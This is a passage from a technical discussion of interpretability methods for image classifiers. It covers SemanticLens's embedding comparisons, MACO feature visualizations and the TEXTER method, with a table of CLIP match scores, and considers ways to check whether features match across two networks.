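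Embeddings are more flexible than labels, but which concepts count as similar depends on the third network. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish are close in meaning, although a network that distinguishes the two animals may treat their stripes very differently. Averaging is also a problem for filters that respond to unrelated things, such as burritos and dogs, because the average may lie between the two and represent neither well. Dreyer and colleagues' method can flag such filters by checking whether their crops form separate groups, but its comparison formula still uses the single average.

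This is probably the most practical method in this section for checking the inversion. It works for weighted combinations of filters as well as single filters, and it uses photographs, which the inversion does not. One could collect the crops for A's feature and for the feature recovered in B, then test whether any of B's other filters are closer to A's feature than the recovered one is. However, Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred dog-related filters in one ResNet-50. Many of them would be close to any dog filter in A, so a high similarity would confirm the topic of a match but not the exact filter.

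### Showing a visualization to CLIP

SemanticLens uses photographs and does not pass visualizations from one network to another. Dreyer and colleagues chose photographs because optimized images often differ from anything in a network's training data. The label-based tools also use photographs. Mikriukov and colleagues did show all their networks patches found with YOLOv5, but these were pieces of photographs.

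*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) presents TEXTER, a method that explains a classifier's decision in words with the help of a visualization. TEXTER picks the six neurons that contributed most to the decision and uses MACO to make an image that excites them. The same classifier then processes this image, and a linear map trained on photographs translates the resulting features into CLIP's space. TEXTER then finds the closest phrases among 130 candidates written by language models. For a photograph of a cat on a sofa, TEXTER returned "whisker spots", while an older method that translates the features of the whole photograph returned "cushions".

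CLIP therefore receives translated features. It receives the image itself only in an evaluation, where it scores how well the phrases fit the image. The text for each score also includes the class name. The table gives the scores for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the visualizations based on them.

| Classifier | Visualization, chosen phrases | Visualization, random phrases | Photograph, chosen phrases |
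|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.233 | 0.230 | 0.308 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.238 | 0.231 | 0.311 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.243 | 0.232 | 0.310 |
| ViT | 0.232 | 0.226 | 0.311 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.234 | 0.226 | 0.310 |

CLIP scores the text as a much worse match for the visualizations than for the photographs. This agrees with *VITAL*, where CLIP rarely recognized the class of a MACO image. The chosen phrases match the visualizations only slightly better than phrases drawn at random from the same candidates. The evaluation has no scores for text about an unrelated class, so it is hard to judge how much of the concept CLIP detects in the visualizations. Even with those scores, the evaluation would only measure whether CLIP can connect an image with a description, not whether CLIP contains a matching feature.

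The classifiers did much better with their own images. ResNet-50 assigned 92 percent of its images to the original class. The transformer ViT did so for only 11 percent of the images made for its ordinary neurons, but for 99 percent of those made for the features of a sparse autoencoder. Tests of the 2020 proposal on transformers should probably start from such features, since an image that fails in its own network is unlikely to work in another.

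Yamauchi and colleagues also used the phrases to compare networks that made the same prediction. For a Bedlington terrier, the phrases for ResNet-50 and ViT described the silver-grey coat, while those for DINO ViT-S/8 described the sheep-like face and narrow muzzle. For a bee-eater, the phrases for both transformers described pair bonding and mating displays. A still image can't show pair bonding, so the transformers may just have responded to two birds close together. The researchers acknowledge that a plausible phrase may not reflect the evidence a classifier used, and that a concept missing from the candidates can't appear in an explanation.

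Part of this method could help check an inverted match without giving one network a noisy image made for the other. One would make an image for the feature in A and another for the feature recovered in B, and run each image only through its own network. Two linear maps would then translate the results into CLIP's space for comparison. Patterns that only one network responds to would distort this comparison less. But the maps are trained on photographs, and optimized images produce unusual activations, so the translation might be inaccurate for them. Testing it on pairs of filters already known to match would show whether it is accurate enough.
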